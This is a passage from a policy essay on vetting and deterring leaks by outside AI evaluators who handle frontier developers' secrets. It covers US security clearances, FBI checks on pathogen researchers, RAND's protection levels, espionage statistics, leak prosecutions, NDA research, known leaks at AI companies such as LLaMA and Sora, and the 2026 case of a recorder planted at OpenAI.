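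The Performance Accountability Council reports that continuous vetting regularly finds problems nobody had reported. That is some evidence that it works, but the council counts alerts and doesn't estimate how many leaks they prevented.

### Whose secrets the government can classify

US law is a bigger obstacle. Under a 2009 executive order, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. They must also conclude that its disclosure could damage national security. A private company's model weights normally don't meet the first condition, even if it would be dangerous for a rival to steal them.

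There are exceptions for private work in a few fields. Some information about nuclear weapons is secret by law no matter who discovers it, and the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. Neither rule covers AI models in general.

The government can, however, classify its own tests of those models. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that includes classified benchmarking, in which officials measure what frontier models can do. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to allow for up to 30 days of government access before release. An outside researcher who helped design the classified tests would have a conventional reason to hold a clearance, but a nonprofit that wanted to study a developer's training logs would not.

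The government could try to extend the clearance system to the models themselves by contracting for them and classifying the weights. The restriction would then apply to everyone who handled the weights, including the developer's own engineers. Foreign engineers would need special permission, and many would lose access under a measure meant to make outsiders as trustworthy as employees.

Mitch and colleagues discuss a less drastic option: the government would clear people in sensitive roles at AI companies even if their work was unrelated to a federal contract. As a partial precedent, the Department of Homeland Security sponsors clearances for some people who run power grids and other critical infrastructure, so that it can brief them on threats. But they need those clearances to see government secrets, and it would be different to use a clearance to certify that someone can be trusted with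 a company's secrets.

Vetting people without giving them a clearance would be simpler in some ways. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible form of help. The memorandum doesn't guarantee anyone a clearance or mention outside evaluators, so METR might have to ask for a check through a developer.

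### Who could qualify, and when

A full US clearance requires citizenship, which would exclude many AI researchers. Just Security cites a survey of authors at leading AI conferences in which 38 percent had earned their first degree in China. Some have since become US citizens and could apply, but they might have to explain close ties to relatives in China.

Non-citizens can sometimes get a "limited access authorisation". An agency must have a compelling reason to use the person's special expertise, and investigators must be able to examine the past 10 years of their life. The authorisation covers a specific project, goes no higher than Secret, and extends only to information the United States would be willing to release to the person's own country. The foreign postdoc in case (c) might qualify if they came from a close ally, but almost certainly wouldn't if they came from China.

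Evaluations also take much less time than clearances. If an evaluator applied for a Top Secret clearance on the first day of Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI in early December 2026, the decision would arrive in early August 2027 at the current average speed, more than six months after the pilot had ended. Even a four-month project like Apollo Research's would end before the decision arrived.

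Evaluators who already had clearances could avoid this delay. The Performance Accountability Council reports that transferring a vetted person within the Defense Department takes about two days. The June memorandum also called for a reserve of AI experts outside government who could help with national-security problems. If the government cleared these experts in advance, they could serve as evaluators at short notice, but the memorandum doesn't specify whether the government will do this.

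If few researchers were cleared, developers and agencies would compete for them, and those researchers would have an incentive to avoid topics that might endanger their clearances. Many of the people best able to find flaws in a model might not be cleared.

### Publishing under government review

Evaluators are useful to the public partly because they publish what they find. Anthropic's October terms give the company no veto over METR's reports, but a government review could give officials one.

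How much of a cleared evaluator's writing needed government review would depend on what material they had seen. Standard Form 312 forbids disclosing classified information, but it doesn't by itself require people to submit everything they write. The stricter agreement for intelligence material requires review of anything that might contain or draw on that material. An evaluator who joined a classified benchmarking project would probably have to submit a later paper on similar dangers for review, even if all its evidence came from public models.

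Courts have mostly accepted this. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by five former officials who argued that the review system was too vague and slow to satisfy the First Amendment. The Supreme Court declined to hear their case.

The government has legitimate reasons to review some AI research. A report that explained exactly how a model had helped to design a weapon could be dangerous, and both the evaluator and the developer might fail to recognise which detail mattered. But the government could use the same power of review to delay an embarrassing finding until after a model's release. An evaluator might also hesitate to publish a warning if it was unsure which parts came from a classified briefing and which from its own work.

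University researchers would have particular trouble. Reagan's directive on fundamental research treats classification as the proper way to restrict federally funded science, but many universities refuse to do classified work on campus. MIT does most of its classified work at Lincoln Laboratory, a separate site. A postdoc, who needs publications to get a permanent job, might do better to study a public model with no restrictions.

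### When the government withdraws a clearance

A clearance would give the government power over an evaluator's career. The Supreme Court made that power hard to challenge in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. The Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's judgment of him. It said that clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials".

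People who lose clearances have some protection. Contractors' staff can usually get a hearing before an administrative judge. Federal law forbids agencies from withdrawing a clearance in retaliation for protected whistleblowing, and courts may hear a claim that the government violated someone's constitutional rights.

These safeguards haven't stopped presidents and officials from using clearances against critics. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954, after he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The US government annulled that decision in 2022. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity chief who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. Trump also suspended the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. Krebs resigned from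 the company a week later.

The suspension at SentinelOne is especially relevant to evaluators because, if one METR researcher angered the administration, a similar order could stop colleagues who had said nothing from working. A lawsuit may sometimes help. In December 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the revocation of a clearance held by Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. But an evaluator could lose months of access while waiting for a ruling.

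An organisation can also lose the sponsor its facility clearance depends on. Under the White House memorandum, national-security agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies, unless an agency grants a temporary waiver. An evaluator working under such a company could lose its reason for holding a clearance because of a dispute it had no part in.

If outside evaluators had to hold a clearance, the government could end their access, as developers already can, even if their work criticised the government's own use of AI.

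### The check on scientists who handle dangerous pathogens

The US rules for handling dangerous pathogens are a closer model than defence clearances. Universities and companies must register with the government to keep certain pathogens and toxins, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, and each scientist with access must pass an FBI security risk assessment. The scientist submits a form and fingerprints, and the FBI searches its databases for legal grounds for refusal, such as a serious criminal conviction, a dishonourable discharge or suspected involvement in terrorism. The approval lasts up to three years.

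Scientists who work with the pathogen don't need a clearance, and their research doesn't have to be classified. Foreign scientists can take part, except citizens of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism who are not permanent residents. A Chinese postdoc, for example, could pass the vetting. The rules apply to anyone with access to the pathogen, including university staff and visitors.

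The Bruce Ivins case showed how little such a check can reveal. The FBI concluded that Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, acted alone in sending the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee later found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

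After Ivins's death, a panel of behavioural experts reviewed his medical records and found a long history of mental illness that should have disqualified him from a Secret clearance. The panel concluded that the Army could have learned of this history by following up on information available to it. A search for convictions would have found nothing. Ivins had also worked among colleagues for decades, which suggests that an employer's long acquaintance with someone is not always much protection.

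After the FBI accused Ivins, the US government asked its biosecurity advisory board whether everyone with access to these pathogens should go through a formal personnel reliability programme, with psychological assessment and close monitoring. In its 2009 report, the board advised against a national programme. It found little evidence that such measures could predict who would become dangerous, and feared that they would drive scientists away. It preferred to strengthen the existing checks and encourage laboratory staff to report worrying behaviour. Since 2012, however, the government has required laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens to assess staff's suitability before they get access and while they have it.

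This approach would suit model weights fairly well. A law could require anyone who can copy them to pass a federal check, whoever employs them, without restricting published research. The approach suits training methods less well because they can spread in conversation, and a developer can't count the people who have heard an idea the way a laboratory can count its vials.

### Government evaluators

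Some outsiders who test frontier models already go through government vetting because they work for the state. In its job advertisements, the UK AI Security Institute has required a baseline staff check and strongly preferred people who could also pass a counter-terrorism check. Some jobs need a higher clearance. British vetting depends heavily on how long a person has lived in the country and doesn't always require citizenship, so it can clear some foreign researchers whom the US system would exclude.

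The institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department. The department reorganised the centre in 2025 and made it responsible for unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, so at least part of its work need not depend on clearances. The centre can also work with defence and intelligence agencies whose staff have clearances. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

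These institutes offer developers outside testing by vetted staff. They are particularly useful when a test relies on a government secret, such as a detail of weapons design. But they answer to governments that may also want to buy or promote the models. A nonprofit can criticise a government's handling of AI more freely, but it would lose some of that freedom if it needed the government's approval to work.

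### RAND's recommendations on personnel

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* relied less on clearances than one might expect. It urged developers to give fewer people access to the weights and to set up programmes to detect insider threats. It also recommended that outside teams simulate attacks, as a RAND newsletter on the report notes. RAND therefore treated a limited kind of outside access as a way to improve security.

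A later RAND report covers the ideas behind the models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, set out five levels of protection for valuable training methods and designs. The first two consist mainly of ordinary good practice, while the others impose increasingly strict rules on people:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main rules for people |
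|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Background screening for sensitive roles, spot checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour, separate NDAs for separate projects |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Approval for foreign travel, disclosure of risky relationships, review of publications, compulsory holidays so that someone else takes over the work |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government clearance or an equivalent check, no remote work, possibly living on site |

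Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a given level of protection would require and leave developers to decide whether it is worthwhile. They don't argue that every developer should reach the highest level. The experts they consulted agreed that insiders were a major risk but disagreed about whether the strictest measures justified the lost productivity.

No clearance could solve the problem Level 5 would create for evaluators, because people with access to the most sensitive secrets would be restricted to a single compartment. To judge whether a developer's training, monitoring and security work together, an evaluator has to look across all three. The METR team at Anthropic would be difficult to fit into such a company, as would a senior engineer with a similar job.

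The report suggests a partial solution at lower levels. In its example, a data researcher needs to know something about a secret training recipe. A colleague with access writes a summary that answers the question without revealing the recipe, and the company logs the transfer. An evaluator could often work from such summaries, but would have to trust whoever wrote them.

### Proposals to vet AI companies' staff

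Most recent proposals concern AI companies' employees. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. It lists personnel vetting among the areas where companies and the government should cooperate, but not among the 10 most important priorities. ClearanceJobs reports that the Intelligence Authorization Act calls for an official playbook on protecting advanced AI, which would cover model weights, insider threats and clearances.

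Just Security proposes that companies adapt the government's 13 security clearance guidelines to vet people for their most sensitive jobs, focusing on foreign influence and financial problems. It also proposes that Congress exempt these jobs from some of the procedural requirements in state background-check laws, though this might make it harder for honest applicants to correct mistakes in their checks.

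Mitch and colleagues offer two alternatives to a full clearance. The government could run only parts of an investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence agencies, and share its findings with the company. This could include foreign nationals, but DCSA would need new legal authority. Or a company could submit names for a check against security databases and receive a simple pass or fail.

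The second approach has a precedent. A now-ended federal programme made chemical plants screen people against the government's terrorist watchlist. The screening identified at least 10 people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access to the plants. The programme covered visitors as well as employees, so an AI version could include evaluators without a new category for them.

A pass-or-fail check on the evaluator in case (b) would give the developer much the same government information as it would get about its own staff. The check could also cover the foreign postdoc in case (c), though US databases might contain little about someone who grew up abroad, and an export licence might still be necessary. Passing would not in itself subject either researcher to classified publication review. But a researcher told only that they had failed could not respond to the reasons, and a developer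 would be unlikely to overrule the result. A fair scheme would therefore need to allow an appeal to someone outside the agency that ran the check.

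## Whether these measures deter leaks

Vetting can only screen researchers before they see a developer's secrets. After that, NDAs, lawsuits and prison sentences are meant to make leaking too risky. The argument for keeping outsiders at a distance assumes that these threats work and that they work better on employees. Criminologists have studied deterrence of ordinary crime in some depth, but there is less evidence on spies and leakers, and only a handful of known cases at AI companies.

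### When a threat outweighs an offer

In the simplest model of deterrence, a person compares the gain from an act with the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. The threat works if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain.

Suppose a competitor offers an evaluator $500,000 for a training method. If the evaluator sells it and the developer finds out, the evaluator will lose $2 million in damages, legal fees and future earnings.

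- At a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected cost is $200,000. The offer is worth more, so the threat fails.
- At a 50 percent chance, the expected cost is $1 million, and the threat works.

The expected penalty equals the gain from leaking when the chance of being penalized is 25 percent. The developer could instead leave that chance at 10 percent and raise the penalty above $5 million, but this works only if the evaluator has that much to lose. Someone whose savings and career are worth $1 million faces an expected loss of at most $100,000, however large the penalty in the contract. The threat of prison can add deterrence when the evaluator couldn't pay a larger penalty.

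The "chance of being caught" is the chance that the developer notices the leak, traces it to the right person and gets a court or an employer to punish them. If, for illustration, the chances of those steps are 30, 50 and 80 percent, the overall chance is 12 percent, and the penalty would have to exceed about $4.2 million to outweigh the offer. If the leaker lives in a country that won't extradite them, the last figure might be 10 percent. The overall chance then falls to 1.5 percent, and the necessary penalty rises to about $33 million. A frightening clause in an NDA may therefore have little effect on someone who expects to be abroad before anyone notices the leak.

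Durlauf and Nagin compare certainty with severity by holding the same product, the probability of punishment times the length of the sentence, constant and varying its two parts. In the evaluator's case, a 10 percent chance of losing $10 million and a 50 percent chance of losing $2 million both mean an average loss of $1 million. Real offenders don't seem to find such risks equally off-putting, though someone who cared only about averages would.

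### Certainty and severity

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research on deterrence in 2013. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of that review, begins with the point that the certainty of being caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin's later chapter, *Deterrence*, refines the finding by saying that the likelihood of being caught deters people, rather than the severity of the punishment.

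This suggests that noticing and tracing leaks matters more than whether the contract's penalty is $1 million or $10 million. It also suggests that evaluators have to know about the monitoring for it to deter them. A developer that secretly logs every file an evaluator opens will have good evidence after a leak, but the log won't discourage the evaluator from leaking.

The finding is limited because most of the research concerns policing and prison sentences for ordinary crimes, which people often commit on impulse. OJP, the Justice Department office that published the summary, says severity has a weak effect partly because criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes. An evaluator who has signed an NDA and had security training is likely to know more about the consequences, and may think about leaking for months. Harsher penalties could therefore deter leakers somewhat more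 than they deter ordinary criminals.

The research also mostly compares harsh penalties with harsher ones, so it doesn't imply that detecting every leak would deter people even if the developer did nothing about any of them.

### How different leakers would respond

The idea that people weigh gain against punishment fits sellers best, because they are already weighing money against risk, but even they may do it badly. Many overestimate what a buyer will pay, and some buyers are undercover agents. Robert Hoffman, a retired US Navy submarine specialist, was sentenced to 30 years in prison after leaving secrets at the foot of a tree for FBI agents he believed were Russians.

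People who leak from conscience may value public knowledge of a danger more than their own careers, and some expect to be caught. Edward Snowden, the contractor who disclosed secret US surveillance programmes in 2013, identified himself within days. A penalty would have to be very large to stop such a person. A developer might do better to leave evaluators free to publish a warning or take it to the government, so that they have less to gain from an illegal leak.

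The threat of punishment can deter careless leaks only by making people take more precautions, since careless leakers don't decide to leak. Checking a server's login page takes an hour, for example, and the threat gives people a reason to do it. But it may also lead them to hide a mistake, so that the leak lasts longer.

A spy under a state's protection may face almost no chance of punishment. Marta Rita Velazquez, a lawyer at several US government agencies, worked for Cuban intelligence from the 1980s. She resigned and moved to Sweden in 2002, three months after a Cuban agent she had recruited pleaded guilty. The United States charged her in 2004 but could not extradite her. A researcher whose relatives a foreign state has threatened is also hard to deter, because the penalty for refusing may be worse than anything an American court can impose.

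### American spies from 1947 to 2015

The most detailed data on people who betrayed secrets come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a US military research office. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans involved in espionage or related crimes and draws on press reports, court records and other open sources. Most had been convicted, but some defected or died before trial.

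Of the 209, 138 held a security clearance when they began, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. About two-thirds had therefore passed a government background check, so passing one doesn't guarantee that someone won't spy. But these figures don't show that clearances are useless, because people usually need one to reach the secrets worth stealing, and millions of cleared people never spied.

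Of the 62 without clearances, 21 had an accomplice with access, 10 relied on their memory of secrets from an earlier job, 5 stole the material, and 16 passed on information that wasn't classified.

Among the 67 spies who began in 1990 or later, 34 were at least 40 years old when they started, compared with about a quarter of those who began earlier. Harold James Nicholson joined the CIA in the 1980s and started selling secrets to Russia in 1994. He blamed a costly divorce, a motive that a check at hiring could not have found. A routine lie-detector test in 1995 raised suspicion, and the FBI arrested him the following year.

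The table adds up the main motive that Herbig's coders assigned to each person.

| Main motive | People | Share of the 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 102 | 49% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 52 | 25% |
| Disgruntlement, usually about work | 27 | 13% |
| Wish to please someone | 19 | 9% |
| Coercion | 5 | 2% |
| Thrills or recognition | 4 | 2% |

These judgments rest on written sources, and spies often give flattering accounts of their motives afterwards. Still, the calculation about money applies most directly to only about half of the spies. All five people who acted mainly under coercion began spying before 1980. Coercion may be rarer than the warnings about it suggest, or coerced people may be harder to catch. The study covers only US citizens, so it also provides little evidence about pressure on foreign researchers with families in their home countries.

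Even the people who wanted money rarely got much. Of the 50 who began in 1990 or later and whose payments are known, 34 received nothing and none made $1 million. Security training could include these figures, since a rational would-be seller who knew them would probably stay honest.

#### Did longer sentences help?

Herbig's figures don't support the idea that harsher sentences deter spying, though they are a poor test of it. Of the people who began spying in the 1980s, 21 percent received prison sentences of less than five years, compared with 42 percent of those who began later. Yet the number of known new spies fell from about seven a year in the 1980s to fewer than three. If severity were the main deterrent, lighter sentences should have led to more spies. The end of the Cold War is an obvious alternative explanation for the fall. The later group also includes more people convicted of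 offences such as breaking export controls, and some recent spies may still be undiscovered.

While serving a sentence of more than 23 years, Nicholson trained his son to meet Russian agents and sell them what he still remembered. The son collected $47,000 before the FBI arrested him, and Nicholson received another eight years in prison.

Detection appears to have improved. Of the people who began spying before 1980, 37 percent spied for at least five years, compared with 18 percent of those who began in 1990 or later. This comparison overstates the improvement, because a spy who began in 2012 and was still undetected in 2015 isn't in the data. The study's biggest weakness is that it also has no information on the people most relevant to deterrence, those who considered spying and decided against it.

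#### A university researcher

John Reece Roth, an emeritus physics professor at the University of Tennessee, was in a position unusually close to an outside AI researcher's. He led a laboratory that worked on drones under an Air Force contract, which prohibited him from sharing the technology with foreign nationals. Roth included graduate students from China and Iran despite warnings that this was illegal, and emailed related documents to colleagues in China. A court sentenced him to four years in prison.

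Roth's contract, his institution and the threat of prosecution did not stop him. He appears to have put academic collaboration ahead of the rule, and does not seem to have been selling information or working as a planted agent. Developers should expect the same risk with researchers whose careers depend on sharing their work. The students had his permission, so checking their records would not have helped. Someone would have had to prevent him from giving them access.

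### Leaks from the US government

People who leak to journalists have had even less reason than spies to fear punishment. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), the law professor David Pozen estimates that the US government had indicted fewer than three in every 1,000 people who broke the laws against leaking, and probably far fewer. It had brought roughly a dozen such prosecutions in almost a century.

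If the chance of indictment is 0.3 percent, as Pozen estimates, the penalty would have to be more than 300 times the gain to deter a leaker who thought only about prosecution. That estimate depends on a guess about the number of leaks, since nobody can count the ones that officials never investigate. But Herbig reports that investigators rarely identified a suspect even when a leak was serious enough to refer to the Justice Department. Between 2005 and 2009, agencies referred 153 leaks, and the department opened 26 cases and identified 14 suspects, equal to about 9 percent of the referrals.

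Leak prosecutions are rare partly because they are difficult, but Pozen argues that officials also tolerate many leaks because they benefit from them. Governments plant stories to test an idea or influence the public, and reporters would quickly recognise the plants if officials punished every unauthorised leak. Agencies also punish leakers informally, for example by excluding them from meetings, and the count of prosecutions doesn't include these punishments.

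Some of this probably applies to AI companies. A developer may not mind a rumour that its next model is impressive, and suing a leaker can confirm that the leaked material was genuine. But a developer gains nothing when a rival learns one of its training methods.

The U.S. government became much more willing to prosecute leaks after 2009, but Edward Snowden still disclosed thousands of documents in 2013. One determined person's leak doesn't show whether the policy deters people in general. The added prosecutions may have frightened others who had less at stake, but no study has measured how many.

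### What studies of trade-secret law and NDAs measure

US states strengthened their trade-secret laws at different times, so economists can compare companies in states that changed their laws with companies elsewhere. *Law and Innovation* (Png, 2017) made this comparison using the spread of a uniform trade-secrets act. It found that stronger protection was associated with more research spending, mainly among large companies and those in high-technology industries.

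The "inevitable disclosure" doctrine lets a court stop someone from taking a job with a rival if they could hardly avoid using their old employer's secrets there. Png and Samila (2015) found that engineers and scientists changed jobs less often where courts accepted the doctrine. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, found that the doctrine reduced innovation, as measured by patents.

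None of these studies counts leaks. A company may spend more on research because it feels safer, whether or not its employees keep more secrets. The doctrine may prevent some leaks by keeping engineers away from rivals, but it does so by limiting opportunity, not by deterrence. California rejects the doctrine, and it would be of little use with an evaluator such as METR, which deliberately works with several competing developers.

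There is better evidence that NDAs change what people say. After the #MeToo movement, California, New Jersey and Illinois restricted employers' use of NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) found that employees' reviews of their companies on the website Glassdoor became more negative after these laws narrowed the NDAs, which suggests that the agreements had been suppressing some criticism.

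So NDAs affect behaviour, probably even among people whom no employer would have sued. But the study measured criticism of employers, which is of no use to a competitor. The result is more worrying than reassuring for AI developers, because it fits the concern that broad NDAs mainly restrict honest people.

### Known leaks at AI companies

The public record of leaks at AI companies is short and includes several disputed allegations. The material involved varies widely, from model weights to a single access key.

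The only proven theft of major secrets by an employee is Linwei Ding's at Google. xAI's allegations against Xuechen Li remain unproven. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 remains disputed, as does its 2024 firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive.

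Employees also make mistakes. In 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had left an access key in public code for about two months. That key gave access to unreleased models, whereas METR's stolen key gave access only to public ones.

Intruders reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026. In January 2024, the weights of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked them. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a company trace a file's source.

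The most serious known leak involving outside researchers and testers is that of Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta began giving the model's weights to academics and other researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, where anyone could download them. Nobody seems to have publicly identified the source.

In November 2024, a group of artists testing OpenAI's unreleased video model Sora put a tool online that let the public use the model. OpenAI suspended the testers' access within hours. The artists complained that they were doing unpaid work for OpenAI's publicity and that its strict publication terms required the company to approve anything they shared. They published these complaints openly, so fear of losing access evidently didn't deter them.

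| Source's status | Cases | Most serious known loss |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Ding; allegations against Li; disputed dismissals at OpenAI; xAI's exposed key | Files on Google's AI chips and supercomputers |
| Contractor or customer | Access to Mythos Preview; Mistral's weights | Weights of an older model |
| Outside researcher or tester | LLaMA; Sora; METR's stolen key | Weights of a model distributed for research |

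The LLaMA leak is the strongest example in favour of restricting outsiders' access. Researchers received the complete weights on their own computers, and at least one copy leaked almost immediately. However, the arrangement was very different from an embedded evaluation. Meta's licence imposed a duty on recipients, but Meta couldn't monitor each copy, and the number of copies mattered a great deal. If each recipient has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 63 percent for a group of 1,000 and about 0.6 percent for a team of six. The same arithmetic would apply to employees if a developer let 1,000 of them take the weights home.

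### The arrest at OpenAI in October 2026

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer arrested on October 9, had worked on the company's product team since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a small recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind the television in an executive conference room. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, dates the alleged act to around September 28. OpenAI found the device two days later, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

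The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. Footage from elsewhere in the office allegedly showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to enter it. OpenAI added a camera, which the FBI says recorded him checking behind the television. OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to work out where the device came from. It saw no sign that he had wrongly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

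Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. His trial will begin on January 20, 2027, before Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage, but they allege that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and planned to leave for Saudi Arabia on October 12, with one-way tickets for himself, his wife and their baby. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* adds that the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his whole bond, which the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, found "problematic". Tse first kept Alfozan in jail. On November 24, Tse said of the government's evidence, "There is no spy story that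 we're talking about right now", and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor.

Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the defence says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation had ended.

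If the jury convicts Alfozan, the case will be an example of the usual threats failing to deter an employee. He had a well-paid job to lose, and OpenAI could dismiss him at once, as it did. But whoever planted the recorder where OpenAI discussed its secrets chose a room without a camera, and someone with a one-way ticket might reasonably expect to leave before anyone could punish them. Either fact would lower the expected penalty without changing the maximum sentence. If the jury acquits him, the case will not be evidence about deterrence.

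### Why few known leaks by outsiders would prove little

No embedded evaluator is publicly known to have leaked a frontier developer's confidential information, but the record is much too small to show that their NDAs work or that evaluators are more trustworthy than employees.

Suppose that a developer has 5,000 year-round employees and admits 50 outsiders for six weeks each, and that everyone has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking per year of access.

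- The employees would produce about five leaks a year.
- The outsiders have less than six person-years of access between them. They would produce about one leak every 170 years.
- If outsiders were ten times as likely to leak, they would still produce only one every 17 years.

An observer who saw several employee leaks and no outsider leaks would therefore have no reason to think outsiders were safer. By the statistical rule of three, after a period with no events, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three divided by the length of the period. Six person-years of access without a leak can't quite rule out a rate of about one leak every two person-years, even though that rate would be absurdly high.

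Leaks are also hard to detect. Google was slow to discover Ding's copying even with its own logs. An evaluator who mentions a training method over dinner leaves no file transfer to find, and the rival who benefits has a strong incentive to keep quiet. A developer that does find a leak may settle privately to avoid embarrassment. Employees' leaks can go unrecorded for the same reasons, but developers have more ways to monitor an employee than a postdoc on a university computer, so the record could understate outsiders' leaks more than employees'.

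The same uncertainty weakens the case for keeping outside researchers at a distance. Nobody has measured how often evaluators leak, so supporters of distance can't show that the rate is high. The LLaMA leak suggests that giving complete weights to a large, unsupervised group is dangerous, but it isn't evidence about six people using a company's laptops. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by reporting confirmed leaks to a neutral body, sorted by the source's status and the number of people with access.

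### Logs, company devices and need-to-know

If the chance of detection matters more than the penalty, developers should pay more attention to ordinary security controls than to the damages clause. These controls can apply to outside researchers as well as employees, although some depend on where the person works.

Logs of who opened a file can narrow the suspects in a leak from thousands to a few, and people who know about the logs may decide not to leak. But logs don't raise the real risk of being caught if nobody reads them, as happened with Google's early records of Ding's copying.

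A company device creates better logs and can block copying, which stops some careless and deliberate leaks. It can't stop someone from photographing the screen or remembering what was on it. Herbig's data on spies who began in 1990 or later give a rough idea of this limit. Electronic files made up 28 percent of the forms in which these spies passed on information, and memory made up 14 percent. They most often handed it over in person, which a company network can't record.

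The need-to-know rule works against every kind of leaker, including a spy beyond the reach of the courts, because nobody can reveal what they never saw. It also makes the threat of punishment more effective against sellers. In the example of the $500,000 offer, a $2 million penalty with a 10 percent chance of detection wasn't enough. If the developer divided the material so that each person's part was worth only $100,000, the same penalty and chance of detection would outweigh the offer. And if only four people knew a secret, the developer would have a much better chance of finding the one who leaked it.

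| Measure | Effect on the calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Larger penalty | Raises the cost, up to what the person can lose | Carelessness, conscience, people abroad |
| Logging | Raises the chance of noticing and tracing a leak | Conversation and memory; logs that nobody reads |
| Company device | Limits copying and improves the logs | Photographs of the screen; memory |
| Need-to-know | Reduces what a person can leak and the number of suspects | Whatever the task does require |

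The developer can use all of these measures with an evaluator who works in its office, just as it does with employees. Need-to-know limits are often easier to apply to the evaluator because they have a defined question. The developer can't control the foreign postdoc's computer or office, but it could give the postdoc less sensitive material or ask them to do the most sensitive work on site.

Need-to-know rules hinder safety research more than the other measures do. An evaluator often can't tell in advance which document will reveal a problem, and a developer that decides what the evaluator needs can withhold the documents that would reveal one. Logging and company devices hinder research less because they let people read widely while recording what they read. They can still discourage employees from speaking frankly if managers see who talked to whom. A developer could limit that effect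 by giving the logs to a security team that opens them only when it suspects a leak, though the team would then catch fewer leaks early.
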